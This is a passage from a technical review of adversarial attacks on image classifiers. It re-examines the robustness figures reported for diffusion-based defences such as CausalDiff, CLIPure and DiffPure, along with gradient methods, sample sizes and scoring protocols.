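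If s hardly moves, the final prediction is nearly the same as the encoder's. Images that fool the encoder should then also fool the version without purification, and its true accuracy under attack would be close to zero regardless of the AutoAttack result. If s moves a long way, factor inference may really be rejecting the perturbation. The paper doesn't report passing adversarial images computed against the encoder alone through all ten steps, a test that would distinguish these cases and take little compute.

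Zhang and colleagues report that the white-box attacks on CausalDiff propagated gradients through purification, factor inference and classification. They do not state whether these gradients included the second-order terms needed to differentiate through an inner optimisation loop.

### CLIPure, a follow-up by the same group

This question matters in practice because the group made this mistake in its next defence. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) moved the optimisation from pixels to the embedding, the vector that CLIP computes for an image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing this vector with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIPure first takes ten gradient steps to make the image's embedding more probable. CLIPure-Diff measures that probability with a diffusion model of embeddings, while CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine similarity to the embedding of a phrase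 with no class name.

Wesego and Rooshenas found that both versions of CLIPure drop to 0.0% accuracy when the attack keeps the second-order terms. Zhang and colleagues have since added a correction, which says their attack code left a PyTorch option at its default setting and so cut off the gradient at the purification loop. When they re-tested both versions with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, CLIPure-Cos was 3.32% accurate on CIFAR-10, down from 91.1% originally.

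They explain how CLIPure-Cos had kept its clean accuracy. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the embedding, and the step size of 30 was very large for a vector of length 1. Each step therefore turned the embedding by almost a right angle, past its target, and the next step turned it most of the way back. After ten steps the embedding pointed roughly where it had started. The purifier had almost no net effect, but it scored 91.1% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks because they had no useful gradient to follow.

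CLIPure-Diff did much better under Square Attack, with 74.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an average of 59.89% over 13 datasets. But its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA, although the original paper reported 94.6% under BPDA with EOT. In the summary of their correction, Zhang and colleagues still call this version exceedingly robust, which is hard to reconcile with the BPDA result unless they mean only against attackers who cannot see the model.

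The correction to CLIPure does not discuss CausalDiff, so it doesn't show that CausalDiff's figures are wrong. The original tests of CLIPure also used only gradient-based attacks, whereas the AutoAttack runs against CausalDiff included the gradient-free Square Attack. Square Attack would have exposed a defence as weak as CLIPure-Cos, but not one like CLIPure-Diff, which largely withstood it and failed almost completely once the attacker had a usable gradient. CausalDiff has the same general structure as CLIPure-Diff, with an encoder that fails under attack and a diffusion model that refines the encoder's output by gradient steps. Its 83.01% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack is therefore best treated as provisional until someone repeats the attack and confirms that the gradient includes second-order terms.

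## Reported results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB

Zhang and colleagues compared CausalDiff with other defences on all three datasets and reported that it had the highest robust accuracy on each. Nobody has yet confirmed that their attacks used the right gradients, so the true accuracy may be lower. Even if the reported figures are correct, CausalDiff clearly leads in only some of the comparisons.

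### CIFAR-10

The AutoAttack budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with 100 steps for the gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. StAdv ran for 100 steps with a bound of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 test images at random. The table gives accuracies in percent. The row for perceptual adversarial training comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the same budgets and number of images.

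| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 | 78.06 |
| DICE | 82.85 | 37.51 | 41.58 | 82.46 | 53.85 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 75.59 | 47.07 | 64.06 | 39.65 | 50.26 |
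| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 | 47.72 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 | 47.20 |

CausalDiff has the highest accuracy under all three attacks. It leads the ℓ∞-trained network by 12 points under ℓ∞ attack, but the ℓ2-trained network by only 1.6 points (eight images) under ℓ2 attack.

Many of the other rows seem to be copied from earlier results. The scores for RDC and the two norm-trained networks match those in Chen and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. RDC's 75.67% is not a multiple of 1/512, so it could not have come from a new run on 512 images. The DiffPure row matches in every column except ℓ∞, where Chen and colleagues report 40.62%. The two leading defences, RDC and CausalDiff, were therefore tested with different attacks, by different groups and probably on different images.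 The attack on RDC treated purification as the identity, while Zhang and colleagues say that theirs propagated gradients through all of CausalDiff.

CausalDiff was 88.48% accurate against BPDA with EOT averaged over 20 draws, compared with 81.40% for DiffPure and 75.67% for RDC. This ranking is not very informative, because attacks with better gradients later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to well below 50%.

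### Averages and union accuracy

DiffPure and the ℓ∞-trained network have almost the same average accuracy, but they are weak against different attacks. The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under StAdv is 2.93%, so it classifies at most that share of images correctly under all three attacks. Perceptual adversarial training has an average only 2.4 points higher, but its lowest accuracy under any one attack is 39.65%.

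CausalDiff's three error rates are 16.99%, 13.67% and 10.16%, which add up to 40.82%, so its union accuracy is between 59.18% and 83.01%.

The clean accuracy narrows this range, because an image that CausalDiff misclassifies without an attack normally counts as an error under every attack. CausalDiff got 50 of the 512 clean images wrong. The ℓ∞ attack added 37 errors, the ℓ2 attack 20 and StAdv two. Even if these 59 added errors were all on different images, CausalDiff would still classify 512 − 109 = 403 images, or 78.71%, correctly under all three attacks. This figure is approximate because CausalDiff makes random draws and can label the same clean image differently in two runs.

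| Defence | Union accuracy, from attack scores alone | Union accuracy, if clean errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 59.18–83.01 | 78.71–83.01 |
| RDC | 47.15–75.67 | 67.45–75.67 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 34.18–71.68 | 58.40–71.68 |
| DiffPure | 0–12.89 | 0–12.89 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 0–2.93 | 0–2.93 |

So if the reported scores are right, CausalDiff's average hides little, and it probably beats RDC on union accuracy as well.

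### How much 512 images can show

An accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images has a 95% margin of about

±1.96 · √( p(1−p)/n ).

CausalDiff's 83.01% is 425 images out of 512, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. The margin for a difference between two defences is larger, because both scores vary. CausalDiff's lead over RDC is clearly larger than chance would explain only under the ℓ∞ attack, where it is 7.3 points with a margin of ±4.9 if the two samples were independent. The lead is 4.3 points under ℓ2, with a margin of ±4.5, and two images under StAdv.

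Zhang and colleagues give two clean accuracies for likelihood maximisation with the DDPM diffusion model, 80.47% next to the AutoAttack results and 83.20% next to the BPDA results. They don't explain the difference of 14 images, which could come from different samples, random draws or settings.

### An attack that changed almost nothing

CausalDiff without purification was 91.21% accurate both with and without the StAdv attack, so the attack may have failed. Chen and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy with their plain diffusion classifier, which scored 93.55% in both cases. RDC and likelihood maximisation each classified about two fewer images correctly under the attack.

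ℓ∞ AutoAttack fools all of these classifiers on many images, though they might still be insensitive to small spatial shifts. Among 512 images, a classifier normally gets some only just right, and a working attack should push at least a few of those into another class.

The two earlier causal defences did surprisingly well too. They are not in Chen and colleagues' table, so Zhang and colleagues presumably ran the attacks on them. DICE's accuracy fell only from 82.85% to 82.46% under StAdv. One version of CausalAdv was 75.60% accurate under StAdv but 8.76% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. Both methods train on adversarial examples, yet the norm-trained networks that Chen and colleagues tested were all below 6% under StAdv. Something specific to the causal methods may make them resist shifts, but a weak implementation of the attack would explain all of these results.

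One useful check that takes fairly little compute is to replace the attack with random shifts of the same size. If these reduce accuracy as much as the attack does, the attack's gradients are useless. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports such a case for a diffusion purifier. A BPDA attack at 8/255, with a U-Net standing in for the purifier in the backward pass, did no better on 100 images than random noise. A second attack targeted a weaker version of the purifier with nine diffusion steps, few enough to differentiate in full. On 64 images that were classified correctly before the attack, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 PGD steps. The figures are not directly comparable because the two versions of the purifier differ, but an attack that only matches random noise clearly gives no evidence about robustness.

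The second check is to keep raising the perturbation budget. Hua and colleagues list this check and say that with no limit, accuracy should drop to zero or to the level of guessing. If CausalDiff were still close to 90% accurate when StAdv could move pixels anywhere, that would mean the attack was broken. Zhang and colleagues report neither check for StAdv.

Passing the usual gradient checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Zhang, Gong and colleagues reported that CausalAdv was 59.17% accurate under a one-step attack, 51.82% under 20-step PGD, 48.05% with 100 steps and 83.65% under black-box attacks. As expected with sound gradients, attacks grew stronger with more steps, and black-box attacks were much weaker. In the CausalDiff comparison, however, the better of two CausalAdv networks was only 24.36% accurate under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. The networks were of different types, so poor training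 could explain part of the gap.

The StAdv column has a large effect on the averages. Without it, CausalDiff averages 84.67% and the ℓ∞-trained network 70.32%, so CausalDiff's lead shrinks from 38.5 points to 14.4.

### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the only attack was ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 8/255. The two adversarially trained networks used extra images generated by DDPM and by EDM, the newer type of diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues report the following accuracies in percent.

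| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 65.62 | 56.25 |
| RDC | 80.47 | 53.12 |
| Adversarial training, EDM images | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 79.69 | 39.06 |
| Adversarial training, DDPM images | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| DiffPure | 39.06 | 7.81 |
| Ordinary network | 78.13 | 0.00 |

CausalDiff leads RDC by 3.13 points, or 16 images if the test set had 512. The test set may have been smaller, because all eight scores for the diffusion-based defences are multiples of 1/128. A score from 512 images has a one-in-four chance of being such a multiple, so the chance that all eight would be is about 1 in 65,000. If the test used 128 images, the lead is four images. The margin of error for the difference is ±6 points with 512 images and ±12 with 128, so the result doesn't show which defence is more robust.

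CausalDiff's loss of clean accuracy is much larger. It is almost 15 points less accurate than RDC on unaltered images. Suppose that a share q of the images a system receives are adversarial. Its overall accuracy is then

CausalDiff: 65.62 − 9.37q,

RDC: 80.47 − 27.35q.

CausalDiff performs better only if attackers have altered more than 83% of the images (q > 0.83). Compared with the better of the adversarially trained networks, the break-even point is about 41%.

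Zhang and colleagues attribute the low clean accuracy to having too few training images to learn S and Z, and to their use of DDPM, whereas RDC uses EDM. They expect more generated images and a stronger diffusion model to help, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also shortened the first phase of training on this dataset, which may have contributed.

### GTSRB

The GTSRB tests used the same two AutoAttack budgets, 512 images, and fog added to the photographs. Accuracies are in percent.

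| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 97.85 | 80.86 | 80.86 | 86.13 | 82.62 |
| Adversarial training, AT-4 | 92.58 | 74.78 | 80.47 | 78.13 | 77.79 |
| Adversarial training, AT-8 | 91.21 | 74.02 | 79.10 | 73.44 | 75.52 |
| Adversarial training, AT-16 | 89.65 | 73.24 | 75.59 | 69.92 | 72.92 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 93.95 | 62.30 | 74.80 | 65.43 | 67.51 |
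| DOA | 76.56 | 31.25 | 36.72 | 68.36 | 45.44 |

The number in each adversarially trained network's name is probably its training budget in intensity levels. The paper lists AT-4's average as 77.69, but AT-4's three entries average 77.79, so CausalDiff's lead is 4.83 points, not the stated 4.93. The paper's introduction also gives CausalDiff's average as 81.79%, which does not match the table.

More than half of that lead comes from the test with ordinary fog, which is not an attack. On the two attacks alone, CausalDiff leads AT-4 by an average of 3.2 points. It leads by two images under the ℓ2 attack and by six points under the ℓ∞ attack. The six-point lead is about the same as its lead on clean images, so the ℓ∞ attack lowers both classifiers' accuracy by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues also mention a test with changed brightness but give no result for it.

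On GTSRB, if clean errors overlap as before, CausalDiff classifies between 63.9% and 80.9% of images correctly under both attacks, and AT-4 between 62.7% and 74.8%. Because these ranges overlap, either defence could have the better union accuracy.

The baselines are also weaker than on CIFAR-10. The table includes no other diffusion-based defence and no adversarial training with generated images. DOA trains against patches that cover part of a sign, so its poor results under norm attacks are expected. Eykholt and colleagues used GTSRB-CNN as a target for sticker attacks in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). It was not built as a defence, so its accuracy of 62.30% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack is strangely high, given that undefended CIFAR-10 networks usually fall to about zero. Road signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, which may explain some of this.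 The attack may also have been weaker than its nominal budget suggests, in which case every score in the ℓ∞ column is too high.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training has improved a little since the CausalDiff comparison. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a diffusion model as a teacher. For each training image, they take the features that a frozen diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy, and train the classifier to produce similar features on the adversarial version. The loss is

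L = L_AT − λ · sim( projected classifier features, diffusion features ),

where L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, sim is cosine similarity and λ is 1.2. At prediction time the diffusion model is gone, so the classifier is an ordinary deterministic network and AutoAttack tests it fairly reliably.

The table compares three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 50 million generated images. The last two are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Accuracies are percentages at the usual attack budgets.

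| Network | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| Vision transformer | 94.35 | 71.31 | 72.00 |
| Vision transformer with diffusion features | 95.13 | 72.03 | 73.68 |

The WideResNet appears to be the ℓ∞-trained network from the CIFAR-10 comparison, where it was 70.90% accurate on 512 images. The close agreement suggests that those images were not unusually easy.

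CausalDiff's reported accuracy of 83.01% under ℓ∞ attack is 11 points above the best of these networks, and its clean accuracy is about five points lower. The 11-point lead is large but may not hold up. Chen and colleagues lowered DiffPure's ℓ∞ accuracy by almost 27 points, from 71.29% to 44.53%, when they used exact gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas report a higher accuracy than CausalDiff's, 88.56%, for TARO-2 with a WideResNet-70-16, under PGD with approximate gradients.

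On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues' best network was 69.95% accurate on clean images and 37.43% accurate under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is below the 42.67% in the CausalDiff comparison, probably because they used only one million generated images for this dataset. They did not test StAdv, so it remains unknown whether diffusion features help against spatial attacks.

### Independent re-tests

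No independent re-test of CausalDiff or RDC seems to have appeared by October 2026. The CausalDiff paper includes RDC scores, but at least those on CIFAR-10 repeat the original figures. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) gives some independent support for diffusion classifiers as a defence. It found a plain diffusion classifier more robust than ordinary networks under PGD, and a version with further training, TMDC, reached 70.02% on CIFAR-10. But these classifiers differ from RDC, and PGD is only one of the attacks used to test RDC.

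Yagoda and colleagues reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a related classifier, a small attention layer on top of frozen diffusion features. In an independent test, Huang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over random draws, and accuracy fell to 17.3%. RDC is less exposed to this problem because its gradients barely change between draws. The CausalDiff paper does not report how much the method's gradients vary.

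The amount of computation required is a likely reason for the lack of re-tests. Li and colleagues estimate that a prediction with RDC takes several hundred times as much computation as one with their purifier, ADBM. CausalDiff needs about five seconds per image. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step would run it 2,000 times for each image. On one GPU, this would take 2.8 hours per image, or 59 days for 512 images, not counting the time to compute gradients.

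Memory is now less of an obstacle. Du and colleagues compute full gradients through long purification chains by storing only some intermediate states and recalculating the rest, and a similar approach should work for CausalDiff's two optimisation loops. A smaller test, on 64 images, would also be informative. At the same speed, its forward passes would take about a week on one GPU. The full-gradient attack in *Keep It Real*, also on 64 images, took two days on two GPUs.

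## How stronger attacks lowered the reported robustness

Independent researchers have re-tested DiffPure but not yet CausalDiff. With the same defence and the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the originally reported 70.64% to between 42% and 48%, mostly because they used better gradients. Some papers report much lower accuracy, in a few cases close to zero, but those figures also depend on how the tester counts random failures and what the attacker is allowed to change.

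### Memory and noise

DiffPure passes each image through its diffusion network 100 times. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so it needs roughly 100 times the memory of a single pass. Du and colleagues tried ordinary backpropagation on a purifier that uses an energy-based model and takes 1,500 steps, and a 16 GB graphics card ran out of memory somewhere beyond 150 steps.

Noise also makes gradients unreliable unless the attacker averages them over enough random draws. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) computed the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each of several sample sizes. The spread among the 20 results shrank until the sample size reached about 64 draws, but most attacks on purifiers use 10 or 20.

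Kang, Song and Li (2023) also argue in *DiffAttack* that gradients can vanish or explode as they pass through thousands of layers. That can happen in principle, but exact gradients later worked well against DiffPure without any special remedy for this, so it was probably not the main obstacle to attacking it.

### Four ways of computing the gradient

BPDA with the identity needs almost no extra memory, but it tells the attacker nothing about how the purifier responds to a perturbation.

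Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, in which the gradient with respect to the image at time t obeys its own differential equation. A solver starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient and follows both back to the noisy input. This gives the exact gradient in theory, but the solver takes finite steps, so the images it reconstructs can drift away from those the purifier produced.

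Lee and Kim show that adjoint gradients can be misleading, using SODEF, another defence that solves a differential equation. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF was 57.76% accurate, four points above the 53.69% of its classifier alone. When they differentiated directly through the solver's steps, SODEF's accuracy fell to 49.28%, below that of the classifier alone.

A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 steps of 0.01 instead of 100 steps of 0.001. The surrogate fits in memory, so the attacker can compute its exact gradient and use it to approximate the gradient of the full defence. The attacker uses the surrogate only to find the perturbation, then tests the perturbed image on the full defence.

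Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the full defence. The attacker runs the purifier once and stores only the image and the noise at each step. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 100 stored images take up little more than a megabyte. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time from its stored image with the same noise, and applies the chain rule:

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t.

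After each step the attacker can discard that step's intermediate results, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li differentiated through 1,000 steps this way. Checkpointing is slower than ordinary backpropagation because it runs every step twice. Du and colleagues found that it took about twice as long.

The same group compared all of these methods on DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, using 510 images for most rows of the table. They ran each attack to the end, saved the attacked images, and purified each one either once or 50 times. With 50 purifications, the defence averages the classifier's scores before picking a class. The figures are accuracies in percent.

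| Attack | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00 | 93.33 |
| Adjoint gradients | 88.33 | 91.67 |
| BPDA | 80.39 | 86.08 |
| DiffAttack | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Shortened surrogate | 50.39 | 50.59 |
| Exact gradients, APGD | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| Exact gradients, PGD | 43.53 | 41.76 |

A tester who relied on BPDA alone would have reported twice the robust accuracy that exact gradients leave.

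The adjoint row is less certain than the others. The paper gives its sample as 100 images, but 91.67% of 100 is not a whole number, and every percentage in that row is consistent with a sample of 60. Nie and colleagues, and later Lee and Kim, got much stronger attacks from adjoint gradients, with robust accuracies of 70.64% and 74.38%, so the method seems very sensitive to implementation.

The surrogate came within eight or nine points of the exact gradients and took about 4 minutes per image instead of 18, so it is a sensible first test. The adjoint method was the slowest, at 23 minutes. The comparison between the surrogate and the exact gradients is imperfect because the shortened denoising also lowered clean accuracy, to 87.06% with 50 purifications.

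### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

Lee and Kim's re-test gives the clearest evidence that the method of computing gradients matters, because it changed little else. When they attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT, its accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from a surrogate. Under BPDA, its accuracy was 81.45%.

They also found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, which kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. They therefore recommend testing purifiers using PGD with EOT, with direct backpropagation if memory allows and a surrogate if it doesn't. The table above suggests that PGD isn't always much stronger, since APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, did almost as well when both had exact gradients. Some of the difference may come from which image an attack saves. Du and colleagues kept the APGD image with the highest loss, whereas an attack that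 keeps any image misclassified on one random draw may keep a weak one.

DiffAttack, also from 2023, adds a second term to the attacker's loss:

L = L_cls + λ · E[ a(t) · d(x_t, x′_t) ].

L_cls is the usual classification loss. The image x_t is the input after noising to level t, x′_t is the image at the same level during the reverse process, d is a distance, and a(t) and λ are weights. Raising the second term pushes the reverse process away from the path it should retrace, and gives the attacker a signal at many points along the chain instead of only at the end. Kang, Song and Li report that DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% under ℓ∞ attacks, and from 78.58% to 64.06% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5.

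DiffAttack's extra term probably contributed little to the drop in robustness. Lee and Kim reached almost the same ℓ∞ figure without it. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack with exact gradients and compared it with AutoAttack using the same gradients. When the label was chosen by a vote over several purified copies, both attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 39.45% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, DiffAttack was the weaker attack, leaving robust accuracy at 42.21%, compared with 32.81% for AutoAttack. The extra term may have compensated for inaccurate adjoint gradients, in which case it is unnecessary when the gradients are exact.

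The table lists the main published figures for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10.

| Test | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84 |
| Kang, Song and Li, 2023 | Adjoint gradients and the extra loss term | 46.88 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, 10 steps | 48.05 |
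| Du and colleagues, 2026 | APGD, exact gradients, 100 steps | 42.75 |

The last four figures are hard to distinguish statistically because the tests used few images. The margin of error is about ±4 points for Du and colleagues' 510 images and ±6 points for Kassis and colleagues' 256. DiffAttack's CIFAR-10 accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that its test used 128 images or fewer and had a margin of at least ±8 points. With a larger classifier and exact gradients, Chen and colleagues measured 44.53% and Li and colleagues 42.2%. Separate groups using separate code have therefore measured roughly the same robustness, which is stronger evidence than the result of any single attack.

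### Gradients that were exact only in name

A checkpointed gradient is correct only if the attacker recreates every step exactly. Kassis and colleagues found several ways this can go wrong in earlier implementations, including a rounding error. A widely used solver library converts the time t into its own number format, so an attacker who recomputes the steps with ordinary numbers evaluates the network at slightly different times. These differences accumulate, and at DiffPure's usual t\* of 0.1, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself.

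Kassis and colleagues list a robustness of 62.11% for DiffPure under another group's attack, which also used checkpointing. That is 14 points above the figure from their own attack, even though theirs took only 10 steps. They attribute the gap to faulty backpropagation in the other group's attack. That explanation seems likely, since the other tests with exact gradients all agree with the lower figure.

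Guided purifiers such as GDMP use a gradient as guidance, so an attack on them needs second-order terms, the same ones that were missing from the original tests of CLIPure. Omitting these terms matters most for MimicDiffusion, a 2024 defence that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Without them, the attacker gets no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but an attack that included the terms reduced it to 25.78%, measured with the label chosen by a vote over 128 purifications.

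Exact gradients do not always make an attack stronger. The network in Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's energy-based purifier used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. The network's second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the exact derivative of each purification step is the identity, and an attack with exact gradients reduces to BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained the network with a smooth activation function. The two versions had similar accuracy under BPDA, 53.5% for the original and 49.80% for the smooth one, but the smooth version's accuracy fell to 6.08% under exact gradients.

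The 6.08% applies only to the retrained network, but the two versions behave so similarly under BPDA that the original is unlikely to be much more robust. A simple check would be to test the original on the perturbations that fooled the smooth version.

### Counting a lucky draw as a success

The errors so far all make a defence look too strong, but randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Suppose an attack checks the current image after each of 100 steps, with new noise each time, and stops at the first mistake. If the defence classifies the image correctly 98% of the time at each step, the image will pass all 100 checks only 13% of the time. The attack will therefore usually report a success, even though the defence will classify the saved image correctly on nearly every later attempt.

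To avoid this, Du and colleagues separate the attack from the scoring and give every saved image fresh noise. With this procedure, DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack was 61.57%, almost 15 points above the published 46.88%. A single fresh purification gave 55.49%, so averaging over 50 purifications explains only about six of those points. The original test's small sample may explain some of the rest. If the re-test is right, DiffAttack's agreement with the other attacks in the table of published figures was largely a coincidence.

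Scoring with one purification is also noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 purifications per image.

In this study, averaging raised DiffPure's ℓ∞ accuracy by almost six points under BPDA, the weaker attack, but lowered it slightly under the stronger attack, which used exact gradients. Averaging makes the more common outcome for an image more certain, so it helps on images that the defence usually classifies correctly and hurts on the others.

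### Repeated tries and majority votes

Suppose one purification of an attacked image leads to the right label with probability p. In a resubmission attack, the attacker sends the same image N times and needs only one mistake. The defence classifies all N submissions correctly with probability p^N. The defender can respond by purifying each submission several times and taking a majority vote, which is right whenever more than half of the purifications lead to the right label. The table assumes the draws are independent.

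| One purification right | Ten tries all right | Vote of eleven right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

Two defences with the same ordinary robust accuracy can therefore respond very differently to repeated tries and to voting. If a defence has a 70% chance of classifying each attacked image correctly on each run, almost no images survive ten tries, but a majority vote over eleven runs gets 92% of them right. If it always classifies 70% of the images correctly and always gets the rest wrong, its accuracy stays at 70% in both cases.

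DiffHammer, which Wang, Fu and colleagues published in 2024, changed the scoring to account for attackers who can submit an image repeatedly, as they could to a login system that blocks a user only after about ten attempts. According to Kassis and colleagues, the tester purifies the image ten times at each step of the attack and counts the attack as successful if any of the ten purified copies is misclassified. Kassis and colleagues use the same score, called worst-case robustness, and add a second one based on a majority vote. DiffHammer's attack is designed to separate the purifier's random paths into those an attacker can exploit and those that only give misleading gradients.

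Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code computed some gradients at the wrong points, because it ran the full purifier in the forward pass but used a surrogate's larger steps in the backward pass. They corrected this and compared several attacks on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and ten purifications. The figures are accuracies in percent.

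| Attack | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| DiffHammer, original code | 22.66 | – | 27.54 | – |
| DiffHammer, corrected | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |
| DiffAttack, corrected | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |

Correcting the gradients helped DiffHammer a great deal, but its special treatment of random paths did not. When the defence classified by vote, DiffHammer did about as well as plain AutoAttack on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues take this as support for their theorem that an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the purifier itself.

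The worst-case columns exaggerate what an attacker with ten tries could do. The attack runs for up to 100 steps, with ten purifications at each, and stops at the first failure, so it gets up to 1,000 chances. An image misclassified after 1% of purifications would almost certainly count as broken, but an attacker who sent it ten times would fail about 90% of the time. The effect is large for BPDA, a weak attack that left DiffPure at 80% to 86% accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests but here appears to lower accuracy to 32.81%.

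The evaluation also lacks a control without any attack. The clean accuracy given alongside the worst-case scores, 89.06% for DiffPure, comes from one purification per image. The classifier also gets clean images wrong after some purifications, so DiffPure's clean accuracy would be lower if each image had to be classified correctly after all 1,000. Without that number, one can't tell how much of the fall to 17.19% the perturbations caused.

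Kassis and colleagues also ran a protocol closer to real resubmission. They finished the attack, purified the final image 20 times, and counted the attack as successful if the classifier made any mistake. After 20 attack steps, DiffPure was 30.86% accurate with the smaller classifier and 35.16% with the larger one, while GDMP was 10.55% and 8.59% accurate. These figures are still poor, and they don't depend on hundreds of chances during the attack.

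Voting over several purifications of each image made the defence more accurate. DiffPure's accuracy rose from 35.16% with one purification to 39.45% with ten and 47.72% with 128, and GDMP's rose from 8.59% to 32.81%. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because the attack on a single purification could stop as soon as one random run produced a wrong classification. Ten parallel purifications added little time on an A100 graphics card, taking 6.54 seconds compared with 5.29 for one, but 128 took 26.53 seconds.

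### Smooth changes that survive the noise

A perturbation must survive most random draws to defeat a vote. Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and the purifier's noise hides these changes well. A smooth change over a whole region is harder to hide, because independent noise averages out across neighbouring pixels. A denoiser has also learned to preserve gradual changes in brightness and colour, because natural images contain many of them.

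Kassis and colleagues built a low-frequency attack on this idea, adapting a method for removing watermarks from images. An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and uses the same weights everywhere. The attack learns separate weights for every pixel, and gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour so that edges stay sharp. It chains several such filters of different sizes, which together can be written as B, and applies them to the image plus a learned perturbation δ. The optimiser then minimises

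ℓ( B(x + δ), y ) + c · max( LPIPS( x, B(x + δ) ) − 0.05, 0 ).

The loss ℓ can be the classifier's average probability for the true label after purification. The second term is a penalty with weight c that applies only when the LPIPS perceptual distance from the original exceeds 0.05. The attack discards any final result over this limit.

On CIFAR-10, the attack averaged gradients over 128 draws, and the defence took a vote over 128 draws. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.73% with the WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with the WideResNet-70-16, or seven and eight images out of 256. GDMP's accuracy fell to 0.00% and 0.39% with the same two classifiers. On ImageNet, with votes over eight draws, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39% accuracy. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier also had only 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

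The attack limits the size of these changes only by LPIPS, and they do not stay within the usual budgets. Moving a boundary between light and dark by even one pixel can change values by far more than eight levels. The 3.13% therefore can't be compared with the 42.75% from exact gradients at 8/255, and it is not evidence that voting fails within the ℓ∞ budget.

The attack is still a fair test of a defence that claims to resist unseen attacks, since attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound, and StAdv, which has no such bound, has long been used as a test. But people should not be able to notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the limit of 0.05 from earlier work on watermarks and perceptual hashing, and they argue that it guarantees imperceptible changes. This is reasonable for large photographs but less certain for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where a small blur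 can remove much of the detail. A test with human viewers on CIFAR-10 would therefore be useful.

### Which test fits which attacker

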